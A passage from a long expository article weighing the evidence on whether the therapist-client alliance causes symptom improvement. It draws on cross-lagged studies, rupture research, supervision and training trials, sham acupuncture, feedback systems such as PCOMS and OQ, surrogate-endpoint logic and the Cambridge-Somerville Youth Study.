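| Symptoms to alliance (c₁) | −.148 | −.215 to −.081 | About 50 minutes |

Both effects are statistically significant. The researchers describe an upward spiral in which a better alliance precedes lower symptoms, which in turn precede a better alliance.

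Marta's scores allow a rough conversion of the coefficients from standard deviations into points. Her PHQ-9 and Session Rating Scale scores each varied by about 3 points around her average. If she rated a session 3 points higher than usual, her next PHQ-9 score would be about 0.2 points lower than it would otherwise have been. If she arrived with a PHQ-9 score 3 points higher than usual, she would rate that day's session about 0.4 points lower. PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a difference of 0.2 is like one client in five improving by one extra point.

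The coefficient for the effect of symptoms on the alliance is more than twice as large as the one for the effect of the alliance on symptoms, but Flückiger and colleagues warn against comparing them because they cover very different lengths of time. A client who arrives distressed may still be distressed when rating the alliance 50 minutes later, whereas the effect of a good session can weaken over a whole week. Flückiger and colleagues also describe a study of panic disorder in which clients rated the alliance before and after each session. Ratings rose during sessions and fell between them, so results can depend on when researchers ask.

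The effect also varied between clients. The effect of the alliance on the next symptom score was about −.09 for clients whose alliance ratings were generally one standard deviation above average, and about −.04 for those one standard deviation below. If the effect is causal, a small improvement in the alliance would reduce symptoms least in the clients with the poorest alliances. The effect was also weaker in clients with more severe symptoms.

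Small weekly effects could still matter if they accumulated, but the total effect over a whole treatment is hard to calculate from the weekly one. In these data, about 8% of an unusually high or low symptom score carried over to the next session. At that rate, even a lasting rise in the alliance would add little. The true figure is probably higher, because each score is compared with the client's average over five sessions, which includes the next session's score. A high score next time raises that average and makes today's score look lower by comparison. If the five scores were pure noise, this would produce a correlation of −1/(5 − 1) = −.25 between one session and the next.

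A shared trend can create the opposite problem. Symptoms usually fall during treatment while alliance ratings rise, by about half a point a week in Klein's trial. Later sessions then have above-average alliance ratings and below-average symptoms, even if neither affects the other. The equations adjust for the previous score but include no term for time, so they may not remove the whole trend.

### Therapists' ratings in treatment for trauma

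Beierl, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy*, studied 230 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. Patients and therapists rated the alliance after sessions 1, 3 and 5, and the researchers compared each rating with symptoms two sessions later.

Therapists' ratings were consistent with the alliance and symptoms each affecting the other. When a therapist rated the alliance 10 points higher, the patient's symptom score was 1.4 points lower at the next assessment. Lower symptoms also predicted a higher rating from the therapist. Patients' ratings showed neither effect. When a patient rated the alliance 10 points higher, their symptom score was only 0.6 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

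The difference between 1.4 and 0.6 points could easily be due to chance, and patients' ratings were so close to the top of the scale that they had little room to vary, so these results don't establish that therapists are better judges of the alliance. Patients' ratings after session 1 did predict symptoms at the end of treatment, as therapists' ratings did.

The therapists' ratings may also have reflected something other than the alliance. Therapists gave lower ratings when patients tended to brood on the trauma (r = −.19), but patients themselves did not. Earlier work had linked brooding to poorer results from this therapy. If therapists noticed the brooding and rated the alliance lower because of it, their ratings could predict poor outcomes even if the alliance had no effect. The model also didn't subtract each person's average, and Beierl and colleagues acknowledge that stable differences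 between people may have affected its results.

### Early gain and expectation in health anxiety

Axelsson and Hedman‐Lagerlöf (2025) tested early improvement and expectation in the same study, *Associations between treatment credibility, patient expectancies, working alliance and symptom trajectory*. They followed 204 people in Stockholm who had a persistent fear of serious illness and received 12 weeks of CBT, online or in person. Participants reported their health anxiety every week. In weeks 2 and 8, they also rated the alliance, how convincing the treatment seemed, and how much they expected to improve.

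| Rating | r with improvement in weeks 0–2 | r with improvement in weeks 2–8 | r with improvement in weeks 8–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance, week 2 | .07 | .16 | .09 |
| Alliance, week 8 | .20 | .30 | .10 |
| Credibility and expectation, week 2 | .38 | .19 | .04 |
| Credibility and expectation, week 8 | .36 | .37 | .04 |

The week 2 alliance rating weakly predicted later improvement, but the week 8 rating's correlation with later improvement (.10) was not statistically significant. The week 8 rating had a higher correlation with improvement over the whole treatment (.33, compared with .17 for week 2), but the table shows that it mostly reflected improvement that had already happened.

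Early improvement explains very little of that early prediction. Improvement in the first two weeks correlated only .07 with the week 2 alliance and .49 with total improvement. Multiplying the two gives .03, a small part of the .17. Klein's trial likewise showed no sign that first-week improvement raised the early alliance. DeRubeis and Feeley's challenge therefore applies mainly to ratings from the middle and end of treatment, which is also where their evidence came from.

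Expectation is harder to rule out as an explanation. The week 2 alliance correlated at .49 with credibility and expectation, which predicted later improvement slightly better than the alliance did. Axelsson and Hedman‐Lagerlöf analysed the two separately, but their correlations imply that adjusting for credibility and expectation would reduce the correlation between the week 2 alliance and improvement in weeks 2 to 8 from .16 to about .08. This adjustment may remove some of the alliance's real effect, because a good therapist can make a treatment seem more convincing, and expectation would then be one of the ways the alliance helps.

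When Axelsson and Hedman‐Lagerlöf split the sample by format, the early alliance predicted improvement in online treatment but not in person. The difference between the formats was not significant, so the result is only weak evidence that the alliance matters more online.

### Ruptures

Researchers can also study whether a good alliance comes before or after improvement by looking at ruptures, which they define as breakdowns in collaboration on tasks or goals, or strains in the bond between client and therapist. During a rupture, either person may withdraw from the other or confront them.

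Some researchers infer a rupture from a sudden drop in alliance ratings. Marta's seven-point drop in session 5 might count as one, although her rating may have fallen because she found it painful to talk about a death. This method can also miss a quarrel that client and therapist settle before the session ends. Researchers can avoid this by asking clients or therapists directly about any tension or disagreement, or by having observers look for ruptures in video recordings.

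*Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that measured ruptures directly. Clients with more frequent or more intense ruptures had worse outcomes, with an average correlation of −.21. This is about as strong as the link between early alliance ratings and outcome, but the estimate draws on only four studies with 301 clients, because 23 of the 27 otherwise suitable studies didn't report the correlation.

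Twelve of the 18 correlations come from one study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. In that study, ruptures in session 15 correlated with less improvement in symptoms (r = −.43 for the number of ruptures) but more improvement in relationships (r = .30). In a treatment programme for 71 sex offenders, ruptures did not correlate with progress.

The pooled result doesn't show that ruptures cause poor outcomes. Most of the correlations are between ruptures and either final scores or change over the whole treatment, which includes change from before the rupture. A lack of improvement could also lead to ruptures, since clients who are not getting better by session 15 have good reason to argue with their therapist.

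Whether a rupture is repaired may matter more than whether it occurs. Babl and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses in which repairing ruptures correlated with better outcomes, at .24 and .29. Their own analysis didn't separate repaired ruptures from unrepaired ones, so its result of −.21 may combine harmless ruptures with damaging ones. The direction of cause is also unclear in the repair studies, since ruptures are presumably easier to repair when the client is already improving.

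### Causes that change from week to week

Comparing clients with themselves does not control for causes that change during treatment. Suppose Marta starts a new job between sessions 5 and 6. She may arrive at session 6 in a better mood, rate the alliance higher and have a lower PHQ-9 score the following week, all because of the job. Comparing her rating with her personal average can't correct for this, because she didn't have the job throughout treatment.

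Technique creates a similar difficulty. If a client learns a useful technique from her therapist in session 6, she may give that session a high alliance rating and feel better a week later because of what she learned. The cross-lagged model would count her improvement as an effect of the alliance. This is a realistic possibility because Feeley found that concrete techniques predicted improvement, and few of the session-by-session studies measured what therapists did or what happened to clients between sessions.

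A passing mood can also affect several answers by the same person. In *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, the study of Filipino clients and therapists, when clients rated the alliance above their own average, they later rated session quality higher. Therapists' alliance ratings predicted their own later judgements of session quality and of how ill the client was. But neither person's alliance ratings predicted the other's later judgements or overall improvement. If changes in the alliance had a strong effect on how the client was doing, the other person would probably have noticed some of it.

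The results also depend on how long researchers wait between measurements. If a good session lifts a client's mood for three days, daily questionnaires will detect the effect but weekly ones may not. Weekly questionnaires may also miss the alliance's effect if it helps by persuading a client to practise a skill that takes a month to learn. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* (2025) compared two intervals in CBT. The alliance and patients' behaviour towards others sometimes predicted each other from one session to the next, but not over four sessions.

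Studies with more frequent ratings don't always find that a better alliance predicts later improvement. According to *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, recent studies with the most frequent ratings found no influence of the alliance on the decline in symptoms. But *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (2026) averaged scores over two or three weeks at a time and found that a better alliance predicted lower symptoms in the next phase (p = .037), while symptoms did not significantly predict the later alliance. That analysis included only 86 people and did not subtract each person's average score, so it doesn't settle which comes first.

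### Why mediation is not proof of cause

Some researchers also test whether the alliance mediates the outcome, meaning that treatment improves the alliance, which then improves symptoms. Axelsson and Hedman‐Lagerlöf cite a review that found this mediation in 70% of the studies that tested for it.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns clients to one of two therapies. The first raises the alliance by 0.5 standard deviations more than the second. Among clients in the same therapy, those whose alliance is one standard deviation higher have outcomes 0.22 standard deviations better. The usual calculation multiplies the two numbers, so the first therapy appears to improve outcomes by 0.11 standard deviations more than the second through its effect on the alliance.

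Random assignment supports only the first number. Clients were randomly assigned to a therapy, but not to a good or bad alliance within it. If clients who were readier for therapy both formed better alliances and recovered faster, readiness could account for all of the 0.22. The true mediated effect would then be zero, even though the calculation would still give 0.11.

The same problem arises in explaining how the alliance works. In therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder, clients practise facing what they fear without performing their rituals. The review of this treatment reports three studies, two of them with overlapping samples, in which how well clients adhered to these tasks fully mediated the link between alliance and outcome. Clients may be more willing to do something frightening for a therapist they trust, but determined clients might also do the tasks, recover and think well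 of the therapist without trust having made any difference. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to strengthen the alliance for randomly chosen clients and check whether those clients then did more of the tasks.

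## What happens when therapists try to raise the alliance or are shown the ratings

Researchers can randomly assign therapists to training meant to produce a good relationship with clients, though they can't randomly assign the relationship itself. The trained therapists' clients should then be, on average, as ill, as hopeful and as ready for therapy as the other therapists' clients, so these traits can't explain a difference in outcome.

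For a trial like this to show that the alliance improves outcomes, the training must raise the alliance, clients' symptoms must then improve more than in the other group, and the training must change nothing else that could have helped. The last condition is the hardest to confirm, because a therapist who learns to talk through disagreements may also get better at choosing exercises, and the trial can't show which change helped. *Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, a review of research on the alliance, describes a more general mismatch between the standard trial and psychotherapy. The standard trial comes from medicine, where an antibiotic kills most bacteria whoever prescribes it, so it is poorly suited to a treatment in which the relationship may be part of the cure.

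Trials also need to be very large. Even if the whole correlation of .22 between early alliance ratings and outcome were causal, training that raised the alliance by half a standard deviation would improve outcomes by only 0.11 standard deviations. A trial needs about 2,600 clients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if clients of the same therapist tend to have similar results. No trial of training or supervision described here is nearly that large, so finding no effect on symptoms is weak evidence that the alliance doesn't affect them.

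### Training therapists

*Can Therapists Be Trained to Improve Their Alliances?* (Crits-Christoph and colleagues, 2006) is a preliminary study of alliance-fostering therapy. *The Therapeutic Alliance*, a handbook chapter, cites it among trials that suggest alliance training has a positive effect. But the study compared clients whom therapists saw before the training with clients they saw afterwards. It had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the therapists would have improved with practice alone.

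Safran, Muran and colleagues developed alliance-focused training, which teaches therapists to notice ruptures and work through them with the client. Safran also worked on a 2020 randomised trial of brief training of this kind. Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues (2024), in *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, report that therapists who took the brief training scored higher on interpersonal skills than therapists who attended a traditional workshop. The comparison is fair because both groups got some training. However, the therapists responded to simulated clients, so the trial doesn't show whether real clients would have noticed a better alliance or recovered faster.

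A larger trial may fill this gap. *Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach* is the protocol for a randomised trial in depression, where up to 41% of patients don't reliably improve and up to a third drop out. The researchers plan to train trainee therapists and their supervisors at several institutes and measure the effects on therapists and patients. The protocol doesn't contain results.

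Lagerberg and colleagues tested deliberate practice, in which therapists repeatedly rehearse one small skill and get immediate feedback. They randomly assigned 37 Swedish CBT therapists to an eight-week online course or a waiting list. Each weekly session included 55 minutes of role-play in groups of two or three. One therapist played a client who, for example, doubted that the treatment suited him, and another gave a single reply. They then discussed the reply and tried again. Two of the eight sessions dealt with ruptures in the alliance.

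Clients' ratings of the alliance fell by 0.40 standard deviations for therapists who took the course and rose by 0.49 for those on the waiting list. The researchers had expected the opposite, and the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .054).

The data are too incomplete to conclude that practice harms the alliance. Therapists recruited their own clients, and the researchers estimate that ratings came from only about 10% of sessions before the course and 6% after it. After the course, 10 of the 19 therapists on the waiting list collected no ratings, compared with 4 of the 18 who took it. If the waiting-list therapists who kept collecting ratings had the best alliances, their group's average would rise even if no therapist had changed. The researchers couldn't follow individual clients because the ratings were anonymous, and they didn't measure symptoms.

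Lagerberg and colleagues suggest that the course may have failed because therapists got feedback from each other rather than from an expert, or because everyone practised the same skills whatever their weaknesses. They also cite a study in which seven doctoral students thought their alliances had improved after similar training, but their clients' ratings did not change significantly. Therapists' own impressions are therefore a poor test of whether alliance training works.

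### Supervision

Supervision is regular discussion of a therapist's cases with a senior colleague. It usually lasts longer than a workshop, and the therapist can apply the advice to a particular client within days.

Bambling, King and colleagues (2006), in *Clinical supervision*, studied therapists who gave brief treatment for major depression. One group received supervision focused on alliance skills, another on what was happening between therapist and client, and a third received no supervision. Clients of supervised therapists rated the alliance higher, and their depression improved more. The two kinds of supervision had similar results.

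This comes closer than the training studies to showing that a better alliance helps, because both the alliance and symptoms improved. But supervision also gives therapists a second opinion on the case, encouragement and a reason to prepare, any of which could have improved the treatment directly. How closely therapists followed the treatment method was not correlated with either the alliance or symptom reduction, which is some evidence that supervision didn't work by making them follow it more closely. Supervised therapists could still have applied the method more skilfully.

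In *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies and could pool 13 of them. The table gives their results as g, which is d corrected for small samples, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive values favour the supervision being tested.

| Comparison | Alliance | Therapist's competence | Clients' symptoms |
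|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision or another passive control | 1.12 (0.21 to 2.03) | 0.95 (0.14 to 1.76) | 0.28 |
| Another kind of supervision | 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) | 0.12 (−0.54 to 0.78) | 0.11 |
| All comparisons | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.24 (0.00 to 0.48) |

The paper's intervals for the two separate symptom results appear to be swapped, but both include zero, so neither result is statistically significant.

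The second row shows a near-zero effect on the alliance, but many of those trials compared two ways of delivering much the same supervision, such as sending the therapist live prompts on a monitor or discussing a video of the session later. The result suggests that the format makes little difference, not that supervision is useless, though the interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

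The results against passive controls are consistent with a causal effect of the alliance, but they could also reflect therapists' competence, which supervision raised by almost as much as the alliance. If supervision raises the alliance by 1.12 standard deviations, and each standard deviation improves outcome by 0.22, symptoms should improve by about 0.25, which is close to the observed 0.28. However, the alliance and symptom results come mostly from different trials, because only two studies in the review measured both. Schreyer and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for all three outcomes.

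In one of the pooled trials, the researchers randomly chose which clients a therapist would discuss in supervision. Those clients did slightly worse than the therapist's other clients. One possible reason is that therapists used what they learned from one case with all their clients, which would hide any benefit. Trials of alliance training face the same problem, so they usually need to randomise therapists, who are always fewer than clients.

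### Acupuncturists who talked and acupuncturists who didn't

Researchers can control a relationship more tightly when everyone gets the same inactive treatment. In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) studied 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, which causes repeated abdominal pain and disturbed digestion. They randomly assigned the patients to a waiting list, to sham acupuncture with almost no conversation, or to the same sham acupuncture from a warm and attentive practitioner. The sham needles slid back into their handles without piercing the skin.

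In the group with little conversation, the first meeting with the practitioner lasted less than five minutes. The practitioner said that the rules of the scientific study did not allow conversation, then placed the needles and left. In the other group, the first meeting lasted 45 minutes. The practitioner asked about the patient's symptoms, life and ideas about the illness. The practitioner also listened actively, expressed sympathy and predicted that the treatment would help. The same four acupuncturists treated both groups. Raters who watched a random sample of 102 videotaped sessions judged that 97% followed the script.

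| Result after three weeks | Waiting list | Sham acupuncture, little conversation | Sham acupuncture, warm practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients reporting adequate relief | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Fall in symptom severity (scale of 0 to 500) | 30 | 42 | 82 |

Severity fell by about half a standard deviation more with the warm practitioner than with the silent one (p = .007). This is good evidence that a practitioner's behavior can change what patients report, because patients were randomly assigned to a practitioner style and the needles did nothing in either group.

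This study is weaker evidence about the alliance. The researchers checked the practitioners' behaviour but didn't report patients' ratings of the relationship. Practitioners in the warm group also spent far more time with patients and told them that the treatment worked. *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"*, a paper on how patients respond to doctors, notes that the warm practitioners gave patients more signs of competence. Any of these differences could have produced the extra improvement. Patients knew how their practitioner had treated them, and they rated their own symptoms, so some may have reported more relief because they liked the practitioner.

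The contrast was also much sharper than in ordinary therapy, because it was between a warm practitioner and one told to stay silent. The difference of half a standard deviation therefore doesn't show how much a client would gain if a reasonably friendly therapist became slightly friendlier. These patients also didn't have to do anything difficult, whereas a therapist may have to persuade a client to face a feared situation, and some clients will like the therapist less for it.

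### When more therapy seems to do harm

In *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015) tried to estimate the effect of the alliance without changing it. They reanalysed a trial that randomly assigned 308 people in a first or second episode of psychosis to CBT, supportive counselling or routine care alone. Eighteen months later, psychiatrists who didn't know which treatment each person had received rated their symptoms on the PANSS, a scale for psychosis on which higher scores are worse. People in either therapy scored about 6 points lower than people in routine care, and the two therapies did equally well.

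Comparing clients with good and bad alliances would bring back the problem that some people both bond and recover easily. Goldsmith and colleagues used instrumental variables instead. An instrument is something that changes the treatment people get but can't affect their outcome in any other way. Random assignment is the classic example, because a coin toss can change someone's symptoms only by changing whether they get therapy.

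A single coin toss can estimate only one effect, and the researchers needed two: what each session does when the alliance is at its lowest, and how much this changes with each extra point of alliance. Their model is

effect of therapy = S × (b₁ + b₂ × A)

where S is the number of sessions and A is the client's alliance rating at session 4, from 0 to 7. The extra information came from combining random assignment with facts recorded before treatment: the clinic, severity, years of education and how long the psychosis had gone untreated. These facts help to predict how many sessions a person will attend and what alliance they will form if they are offered therapy.

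In an invented example, two clinics randomly assign clients to therapy or routine care, and those offered therapy attend ten sessions on average. At the first clinic, their average alliance rating is 6, and their symptom scores end up 15 points lower than the routine-care group's, or 1.5 points lower per session. At the second, the average rating is 4, and scores end up 5 points higher than the routine-care group's, or 0.5 points higher per session. A 2-point difference in alliance goes with a 2-point difference in the effect per session, so each point of alliance lowers the symptom score by 1 point per session (b₂ = −1). At an alliance of zero, each session would therefore raise the score by 4.5 points (b₁ = 4.5). Because the groups are randomly assigned, these estimates don't depend on whether clients who bond well would have recovered anyway.

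The calculation works only if the alliance and attendance are the sole reasons therapy helped more at one clinic than at the other. If the first clinic had better therapists, the formula would count the benefit of their skill as an effect of the alliance. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because clients weren't randomly assigned to clinics. Goldsmith and colleagues have to make the same assumption about all their instruments. For example, they must assume that a client with more education gains no more from a session than a client with less education and the same alliance. That assumption is questionable for CBT, which involves examining one's own beliefs and often written homework.

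Each extra session lowered the final PANSS score by 2.9 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.9) at the highest possible alliance rating and raised it by 7.7 points (1.0 to 14.5) at the lowest. Goldsmith and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that the alliance has a causal effect on symptoms, and as evidence that therapy with a poor alliance does harm.

The estimate of harm is less certain than the intervals suggest. The model assumes that the effect of therapy changes linearly across the range of alliance ratings. The estimated effect is zero at a rating of about 5.1 out of 7, which implies that therapy harms even clients who rate the alliance at 4 or 5. At a rating of zero, six sessions would add 46 points to the symptom score, more than seven times the average benefit of therapy in the trial. Clients rarely give ratings that low, so this figure probably comes from extending the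 line beyond most of the data.

Alliance ratings were also missing for 45% of the treated clients. The researchers used a method that allows for missing ratings, provided that the recorded data can account for who is missing. This may not be true if the clients with the worst alliances were the least willing to fill in the form.

Goldsmith and colleagues advise against persisting with therapy for psychosis when the alliance is poor. They cite an analysis of another trial, in which continued attempts to deliver the full treatment to poorly engaged clients seemed to make their symptoms worse. A direct test would randomly assign clients with poor alliances to continue, stop or change therapist. Without such a test, a clinic that follows the advice risks withdrawing help from people who would have benefited.

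### Showing therapists the ratings

Therapists often don't realise that a client is getting worse. *Collecting Client Feedback* (Lambert and Shimokawa, 2011) describes a study in which therapists made 550 predictions about their clients' outcomes. They knew that about 8% of clients at their clinic deteriorated, which would mean about 44 predictions of deterioration, but they made only three. Feedback systems are meant to correct this by showing therapists what clients report while there is still time to respond.

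The Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS) uses the Outcome Rating Scale and the Session Rating Scale, the symptom and alliance forms that Marta filled in at each session. Client and therapist normally discuss the answers in the session. Lambert and Shimokawa pooled three trials with 558 clients and found an effect of r = .23 (g = 0.48). If outcomes are bell-shaped, the average client whose therapist used the system did better than about 68% of clients whose therapists didn't use it.

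In the first trial, at a university counselling centre, 80% of clients in the feedback group improved reliably, compared with 54% of those without feedback. The analysis covered only 74 of the 131 clients who started. In the second trial, which randomised 17 trainee therapists, 67% of clients improved reliably with feedback, compared with 41% without.

The third trial studied 205 Norwegian couples. Of those who replied six months after therapy, 18% in the feedback group had separated or divorced, compared with 34% in the other group. All three trials measured improvement with the Outcome Rating Scale, the same form that clients had been filling in and discussing with their therapist, so clients might have learned to give higher scores without feeling better. That can't explain a difference in separations. But separation is an ambiguous outcome, since some couples had come to therapy to part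 on good terms.

Reviews of a broader range of feedback found smaller effects. Lambert and Shimokawa cite a 2009 meta-analysis of 12 studies of feedback on mental health, with an average effect of d = 0.10, and a review of 30 trials with d = 0.21. These include feedback such as screening results sent to family doctors, so they are not direct replications. Later meta-analyses with more trials have also mostly found smaller effects than the early figure for PCOMS. Lambert and Shimokawa caution that few research groups had produced the early results and that every study relied on self-report.

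The best-studied alternative is the OQ system, named after the Outcome Questionnaire-45. It compares each client's distress with the usual course for clients who started at the same level of distress, and warns the therapist when a client falls behind. The results below are for clients who triggered a warning and completed treatment.

| What the system provided | Clients who deteriorated | Clients who clearly improved | Effect on final score (r) |
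|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 20% | 22% | – |
| Progress feedback to the therapist | 9% | 38% | .25 |
| Progress feedback to therapist and client | 15% | 45% | .25 |
| Progress feedback and support tools | 6% | 53% | .33 |

The support tools include a 40-item questionnaire whose first 11 items cover the therapeutic relationship, so the difference between the second and last rows roughly indicates how much alliance feedback adds to symptom feedback. The comparison is imprecise because the 95% intervals for the two effects overlap (.15 to .34 and .25 to .40) and the other 29 items cover topics such as motivation, social support and life events.

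In one case from the paper, a student's distress was rising as her wedding approached, and the system alerted her therapist. Her questionnaire answers suggested that she lacked social support, and he learned that her parents disapproved of her fiancé. He began helping her get on better with them, and her scores improved. Feedback may well have helped her, but the problem it uncovered was in her family.

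PCOMS trials can't separate the effects of the two kinds of feedback either, because therapists see the symptom and alliance forms in the same session. A trial could separate them by randomly assigning clients to the symptom form, the alliance form, both or neither. It would also need an outcome measure that therapists never see, and an alliance measure to check whether feedback improves the relationship. The pooled PCOMS results don't include an effect on the alliance.

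These trials used ratings to help therapists respond to individual clients. Ranking or rewarding therapists by their ratings is a different intervention and would give them a reason to seek high scores. Lambert and Shimokawa warn that ratings may be inaccurate when clients stand to gain from overstating or understating their problems. *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?* advises clinics to treat a rating as a reason to ask the client what felt helpful or unclear, not only as a measure of the therapist's performance.

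### Giving clients the treatment they prefer

Clinics can also try to please clients before therapy begins by offering the kind of treatment they want. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (2018) pooled 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Clients who got their preference had better outcomes than those who didn't (d = 0.28), and not getting it was associated with 1.79 times the odds of dropping out. If 30% of clients who didn't get their preference dropped out, that odds ratio would imply a dropout rate of about 19% among those who did.

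Accommodating preferences could strengthen the alliance, since agreement on tasks is part of it. But clients who get their choice may expect more from the treatment, or they may know something about what suits them. Disappointment could also account for part of the difference, because the comparison group got a treatment they didn't want. The effect varied with study design, diagnosis, and when and how researchers measured outcome.

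At least in this case, what clients want also seems to help them. But the preferences concerned the conditions and activities of treatment, and a client can prefer a therapy overall while disliking parts of it, such as the homework.

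## Whether ratings can tell which treatment works better

Marta's clinic compares her alliance rating with Jonas's, and both clients get the same kind of therapy. A rating that is useful for that comparison may not help a clinic decide which of two therapies to offer.

Average client ratings can favour the less effective of two therapies, even if ratings within each therapy are a fair guide to who is improving. Clients of the same therapy get roughly the same help, so those who rate it highly are often those it suits. Different therapies give different help, and clients may rate a pleasant but ineffective therapy above one that asks them to do something unpleasant that works.

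### The surrogate test

Medical researchers call an early measure a surrogate when they use it in place of a later outcome to decide which treatment is better. A surrogate famously failed in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die than people who don't, and two of the drugs in the trial suppressed those beats well. But more patients died on these drugs than on a placebo.

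The extra beats did predict which patients would die. What they failed to predict was which treatment would save more lives, and that is what a surrogate is for. To test whether a rating can do this in psychotherapy, researchers would need to:

1. collect randomised trials that compared two treatments and measured both the rating and the outcome in each arm (each treatment group)
2. calculate, for every trial, the difference between the arms in average rating (ΔR) and in average outcome (ΔO)
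3. fit a line through the results, with one point per trial: ΔO = a + b × ΔR + error

A good surrogate has a clearly positive slope b, so the better-rated treatment tends to have the better outcome. Its intercept a is close to zero, because treatments that clients rate equally should work equally well. The points should also lie close to the line. If they are widely scattered, the better-rated treatment may have the better outcome only slightly more often than not, and a clinic that uses ratings to choose between two treatments will often choose the worse one.

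Each trial gives only one data point, even if it has 500 clients, so the test needs many trials. They also need to be large, because small trials can make a useless rating look informative. Suppose both arms of every trial get the same therapy. By chance, one arm will contain slightly more clients who are easy to help, and that arm will tend to have both higher satisfaction and more improvement. If satisfaction and improvement correlate at .36 among clients, these chance differences between arms will also correlate at .36 across trials, even though the treatments are identical.

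### Two invented therapies

Suppose a clinic randomly assigns 200 people with depression to one of two therapies. Clients in the supportive therapy talk about their week with a sympathetic listener, while those in the demanding therapy also carry out tasks they have been avoiding. The clinic then divides each group into a less satisfied half and a more satisfied half.

| Clients | Supportive: average CSQ-8 | Supportive: average fall in PHQ-9 | Demanding: average CSQ-8 | Demanding: average fall in PHQ-9 |
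|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less satisfied half | 26 | 3.5 | 23 | 7 |
| More satisfied half | 30 | 6.5 | 27 | 10 |
| All | 28 | 5 | 25 | 8.5 |

In both therapies, the more satisfied half of clients improved by 3 points more than the less satisfied half. If improvement has a standard deviation of 5 points, this gap corresponds to a correlation of about .38 between satisfaction and improvement, close to the .36 that Pedersen and colleagues found among outpatients in Trondheim. Satisfaction therefore predicts improvement about as well here as it does in a real clinic.

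The supportive therapy scores 3 points higher on satisfaction but does 3.5 points worse on depression. Even the less satisfied clients of the demanding therapy improved more than the more satisfied clients of the supportive one. A manager who applied the correlation of .38 to the difference in satisfaction would expect the supportive therapy to do about 2.3 points better.

Pooling all 200 clients wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the correlation would still be positive, at about .13. The clinic also wouldn't notice anything wrong after dropping the demanding therapy, because its satisfaction scores would go up and its satisfied clients would still be the ones who had improved most.

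The numbers show only that such a reversal is possible. How often it happens depends on why people like a treatment, and we need real trials to find that out.

### The boys of Cambridge and Somerville

The best-known real case is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a programme of counselling and friendship for boys that the Harvard physician Richard Clarke Cabot founded in 1935 to prevent delinquency in two Massachusetts cities. Psychologists sorted 650 boys from working-class districts into pairs with similar health, intelligence, behaviour and family background (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022, *Cohort Profile*). With a few exceptions, a coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor.

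The counsellors visited about twice a month. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their parents. The boys took part for an average of five and a half years. The control group got no special services. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and ended the programme in 1945.

McCord (1978), in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, traced the participants in middle age and asked the men who had had counsellors how, if at all, the programme had helped them. About two-thirds felt that it had helped and improved their lives, according to *Is Counselling Useful?* (Ring, 1995), an article for a sceptics' magazine. That figure can cover only the 113 men (54%) who returned McCord's questionnaire, and the others may have been less positive.

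The men who talked to the researchers remembered their counsellors warmly. In Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, McCord's son, who helped trace the men, says some called the programme one of the best things in their lives. McCord's research assistant recalls men who said they would have gone to prison without it.

The control group gives a good idea of what would have happened to him without a counsellor. The first three rows below are Ring's figures, the fourth comes from McCord's later analysis, and the last is from a follow-up to the end of 2017. Each group had 253 boys, although researchers couldn't trace all of them.

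| Result | Boys with counsellors | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile criminal record | 72 | 67 |
| Serious adult crime | 49 | 42 |
| Minor adult crime | 119 | 126 |
| Serious crime, early death, alcoholism or severe mental illness | 105 | 81 |
| Death by the end of 2017 | 231 | 215 |

The programme clearly didn't achieve its aim of preventing crime. The most favourable result comes from 1948, when 8 boys with counsellors and 15 controls had been in institutions for older offenders. But these numbers are small, and similar numbers from each group had been in juvenile institutions.

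### Whether the programme did harm

McCord went further and concluded that the programme had damaged the boys. The strongest evidence is in the fourth row of the table. In the later analysis, reprinted as McCord (2009), 42% of the men who had counsellors as boys and 32% of the controls had at least one of these bad outcomes (p = .02). That is about one extra person with a bad outcome for every ten or eleven boys in the programme, though the true difference could be from about 1 to 18 percentage points.

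Critics object that the 1978 analysis didn't compare the matched pairs, so the 26 men whom McCord hadn't yet found could have distorted it. This matters less because the later analysis did compare pairs. A more serious objection is that McCord's main result on crime concerned only men with at least one conviction. Among them, those who had had counsellors were more likely to have two or more convictions, but random assignment doesn't make the convicted men in the two groups comparable.

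The groups may also have differed slightly from the start. On 19 of 20 background measures, the small differences between them favoured the controls. Because the measures overlap, chance is more likely to produce this pattern than if they were independent. Still, 31% of the boys with counsellors had absent fathers, compared with 23% of the controls.

McCord had found more deaths before the age of 35 among men from the programme, but this part of the apparent harm did not last. In *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) followed both groups until most of the men had died. Within matched pairs, the risk of death was 1.05 times as high for those who had had counsellors (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11), and deaths before 40 did not differ significantly either.

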